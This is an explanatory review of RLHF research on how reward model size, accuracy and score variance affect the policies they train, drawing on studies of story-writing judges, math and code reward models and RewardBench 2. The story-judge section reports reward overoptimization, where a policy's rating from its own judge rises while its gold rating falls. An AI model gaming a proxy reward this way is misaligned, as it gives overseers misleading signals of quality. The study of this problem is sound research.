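When returns to data diminish this quickly, a large saving in comparisons can mean only a small difference in quality. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons would raise it by 11%, and going from a million to a billion would raise it by 22%. A method that raises the gain by these amounts could therefore be reported as a tenfold or a thousandfold saving in data.

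## Whether a larger or more accurate reward model trains a better policy

In most experiments, a larger reward model trains a somewhat better policy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts policy quality less reliably than size does, and a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or how well a reward model suits a particular policy.

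### Training story writers with generative judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tests reward model size and accuracy in creative writing, where no program can check an answer. Its reward models, or judges, are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge picks the better of two stories written for the same prompt. Direct judges output only the verdict, while reasoning judges write out their reasoning first.

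The researchers used these judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO. Ordinary DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes that response more likely relative to the other. The updated policy writes the next pair, so the judge must compare new kinds of responses as the policy learns to write them. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which its two verdicts canceled out.

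The researchers trained a 32B Qwen3 model as the gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the higher-voted story in each pair as the preferred one. It picked the higher-voted story in 79% of held-out pairs. They used its choices on about 21,800 more pairs to train the smaller judges. They also used it to compare stories from different stages of policy training and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

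### More accurate judges, weaker policies

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the direct judges did on fixed pairs of human-written stories. But the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows how far ahead the direct judge's policy was at its peak, as scored by the gold evaluator.

| Policy | Judge | Lead with the direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
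|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 Elo, or an expected win rate of 67%. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of story comparisons. Each judge trained only one policy per setting, and a second training run could have given a different result.

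A separate test compared versions of the same 4B reasoning judge from different points in its training. Accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. Both versions reasoned before answering and were trained the same way, so the format of the verdict can't explain this result. The difference could be due to chance, since the researchers do not report repeated runs.

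Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more Elo between their peak and the end of training, 130 on average compared with 60 under direct judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, a clear case of overoptimization. At step 460, a policy that learned from an untrained 4B judge with only about 60% accuracy had a higher gold rating, 542. But the ratings fluctuate considerably, and ten steps earlier the order was reversed.

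The experiment does not show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. The direct judges learned by imitating the gold evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts without checking the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that lead to correct verdicts on Reddit stories but not on the policy's own stories, but they did not test this.

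The kind of mistakes a reward model makes could also matter more than how many it makes. A reward model whose errors always favor sentimental endings trains the policy to write them, even if it is as accurate on a fixed set of stories as a reward model whose errors are random.

### How much depends on the gold evaluator

The gold evaluator is a direct judge from the Qwen3 family, so it may share some of the other direct judges' preferences. As a check, the researchers had a 235B Qwen3 model compare stories from the peak policies. It chose the direct judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. The combined result, 42 of 80 (95% interval 42% to 63%), is one the researchers call inconclusive.

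The check is more informative about the size of the advantage. The leads of 135 and 269 Elo under the gold evaluator in these settings imply win rates of 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins out of 80, which is well outside the second judge's interval. The second judge had different instructions and may have applied different criteria, but much of the direct judges' advantage seems to depend on which evaluator compares the stories.

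A policy could also get a high gold rating despite a loss of variety. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's peak had the same opening line. An evaluator that is given two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others begin the same way. No people rated the stories, and all the judges and policies came from one model family, so the advantage of direct judges may not hold for other families or for human readers.

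### What a larger judge added

The 4B policy did best in the study when trained with the 14B direct judge, so a judge more than three times the policy's size was still useful. Averaged over the five best points in each run, the policy's gold rating was 1,467 with the 4B direct judge, 1,513 with the 8B and 1,630 with the 14B. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size. The policy's rating was 1,488 with the 8B reasoning judge, slightly higher than the 1,437 with the 14B.

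The researchers fitted the ratings to the logarithms of judge size and policy size. In this fit, each doubling of a direct judge's size goes with a gain of 136 Elo, meaning the resulting policy would beat the smaller judge's policy 69% of the time. For reasoning judges, the gain is 116 Elo. The fit uses six coefficients for only 16 runs, so it is a weak basis for predicting other runs. From 4B to 14B, the direct judges' gain was only about 90 Elo per doubling, which suggests that gains were larger among the smaller judges.

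Doubling the policy's size was associated with a larger gain of 176 Elo under direct judges. An 8B policy trained with a 4B direct judge reached 1,645 Elo, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy trained with an 8B direct judge. Under reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge scored higher, at 1,488 compared with 1,402 for the 8B policy with the 4B judge. A developer might still prefer the larger judge, because a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it, while the judge is needed only during training.

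### Math and code with larger scalar reward models

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that a larger reward model helped less on tasks with checkable answers. They trained scalar reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of preference comparisons and of math and code solutions labeled right or wrong. They then used each to train a 9B GLM4 policy.

Training used both PPO and GRPO, a simpler algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table gives the policy's average score on five tests of math, science, coding and general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 50.7.

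| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 | +1.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 | +1.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 | +0.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 | +0.8 |

The 32B reward model trained a better policy than the 9B one in all four comparisons, by about one point on average, or 0.6 points per doubling in model size. This difference is small, but reinforcement learning with the 9B reward model had added only 1.9 points, so the larger one increased the total gain by about half. With the 9B reward model, sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of 4 helped nearly as much as the increase in size did.

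On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general response quality, however, the policy did better with the 9B reward model than with the larger one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted to noise in the preference labels. Even on reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning produced only part of the improvement seen with best-of-n sampling. As training continued on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but math and coding scores leveled off early.

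Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. Gao and colleagues also found a smaller gain for the larger of their two policies. A smaller gain is compatible with the higher Elo ratings of larger story-writing policies, because those ratings measure final quality and a larger policy starts out better. The researchers who used the 32B reward model also trained a 200B one, but they used it only to compare policies of different sizes. Their direct evidence on reward model size therefore comes only from comparing the 9B and 32B reward models.

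The researchers in the same study enlarged a reward model's training set of math solutions either by adding questions or by adding solutions to the same 11,000 questions. For a given number of solutions, more questions gave better best-of-n results, which suggests that a labeling budget is better spent on new questions than on more solutions to existing ones. The result also makes it more likely that prompt variety contributed to the improvement that Aouad and colleagues measured.

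### How well accuracy predicts the policy

If size helps mainly by making the reward model more accurate, accuracy should predict how good the policy becomes. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built on the same 8B Llama 3 model, each trained on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they trained one policy on the proxy and one on the gold reward, then calculated how much of the gold-trained policy's improvement the proxy-trained policy achieved.

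The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A more accurate proxy usually led to a better policy, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

Accuracy would be enough if the proxy's only errors were independent noise, with both the noise and the gold scores normally distributed. In that case, the gold reward rises by a fixed share d of any increase in the proxy reward. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

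accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

| Accuracy against the gold reward | Share of the proxy's increase that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under this model, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would nearly double the real improvement from the same increase in proxy reward. The experiments included clear exceptions to the pattern. One gold reward hardly fell as optimization continued, while another fell for almost every proxy, even at similar levels of accuracy. Independent noise alone can't cause such a fall, so the proxies must also have had errors that optimization could exploit.

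For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative on test pairs of a middling and a poor response, while for PPO it was most informative on pairs of a good and a middling response. PPO probably needs the better pairs because it changes the policy more, so its responses soon become good. A larger reward model could therefore be more accurate overall because it gets more easy pairs right, but be little more useful for PPO. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because all ten reward models were the same size.

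### Equal accuracy, different speeds

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gap between the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, the policy gets almost no signal about which to prefer.

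"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both the proxy reward and the gold reward, however accurate the reward model is.

A small example shows how two perfectly accurate reward models can differ. Suppose a policy can give a good answer, an ordinary answer or nonsense. At first, it gives the good answer 10% of the time, nonsense extremely rarely, and the ordinary answer the rest of the time. Each answer has its own adjustable weight, and training follows the exact gradient of the average score.

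Let p be the probability of the good answer and Δ the gap between its score and the ordinary answer's. While the probability of nonsense is negligible, the log odds of the good answer rise at the rate 2Δp(1 − p), so p takes a training time of 6.64/Δ to rise from 10% to 50%. The last column of the table converts this time into steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Reward model | Good | Ordinary | Nonsense | Accuracy on the three pairs | Initial reward variance | Steps to reach 50% |
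|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced scores | 1 | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0.09 | 66 |
| Compressed scores | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 100% | 0.0009 | 664 |
| Overrated nonsense | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 33% | 0.09 | 66 |

The first two reward models rank every pair correctly and use the same range of scores, but the policy takes ten times as long to learn the same behavior from the second. This is because the second model uses most of its range to separate nonsense from everything else, and the policy hardly ever writes nonsense. The third model ranks two of the three pairs incorrectly, yet the policy learns as quickly from it as from the first. With far more training, however, the policy would drift toward nonsense, because the third model gives nonsense the highest score.

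Rescaling can remove some of this difference. GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation over the sampled responses, so in this example the policy would learn equally fast from the first two reward models. The division would also magnify any noise in the compressed scores. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in experiments with GRPO.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8B Pythia policy and used the 8B reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the compressed one and the gold reward, all on the same scale.

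| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes, one proxy worked better than the gold reward itself.

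The negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical, because the experiment included only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more when training runs longer, because the gold reward leveled off sooner with the trained proxies and could start to fall.

None of these tests varied the size of the reward model, so the effect of size on reward variance is still unknown. Low variance may be one reason policies changed more slowly when trained against the largest proxy in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Slow training can make a large reward model look both less useful and safer than it is.

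Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The best reward model differed between policies, so a single leaderboard can't rank reward models correctly for every policy.

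### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict a reward model's ability to choose good responses. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from an 8B Tülu 3 policy, on seven tests that included math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result across the seven tests was 0.87.

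They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. The next table gives the range of results for each group of reward models, with best-of-16 results for comparison.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
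| Built on Tülu, labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. For best-of-16, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.66. The benchmark is therefore useful for detecting broken reward models before PPO, but it is a poor way to choose among working ones.

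The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct are the most puzzling. They were the best at picking from the same policy's responses, so they must have been able to rank what the policy wrote before training, at least on the best-of-16 tests. The problem seems to arise during PPO. Their scores may have been too close together for this policy, or their rankings may have worsened as its responses changed. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

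The nine matching reward models all led to nearly the same score, close to the 60.3 of a Tülu 3 model trained on similar comparisons with DPO. Something other than the reward model's accuracy may have limited further improvement, perhaps the policy or the training prompts. All 17 reward models had 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might still have trained a better policy.

For best-of-n, a developer can reasonably start with the reward models that score highest on the benchmark. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own lineage, using prompts like those the policy will train on.
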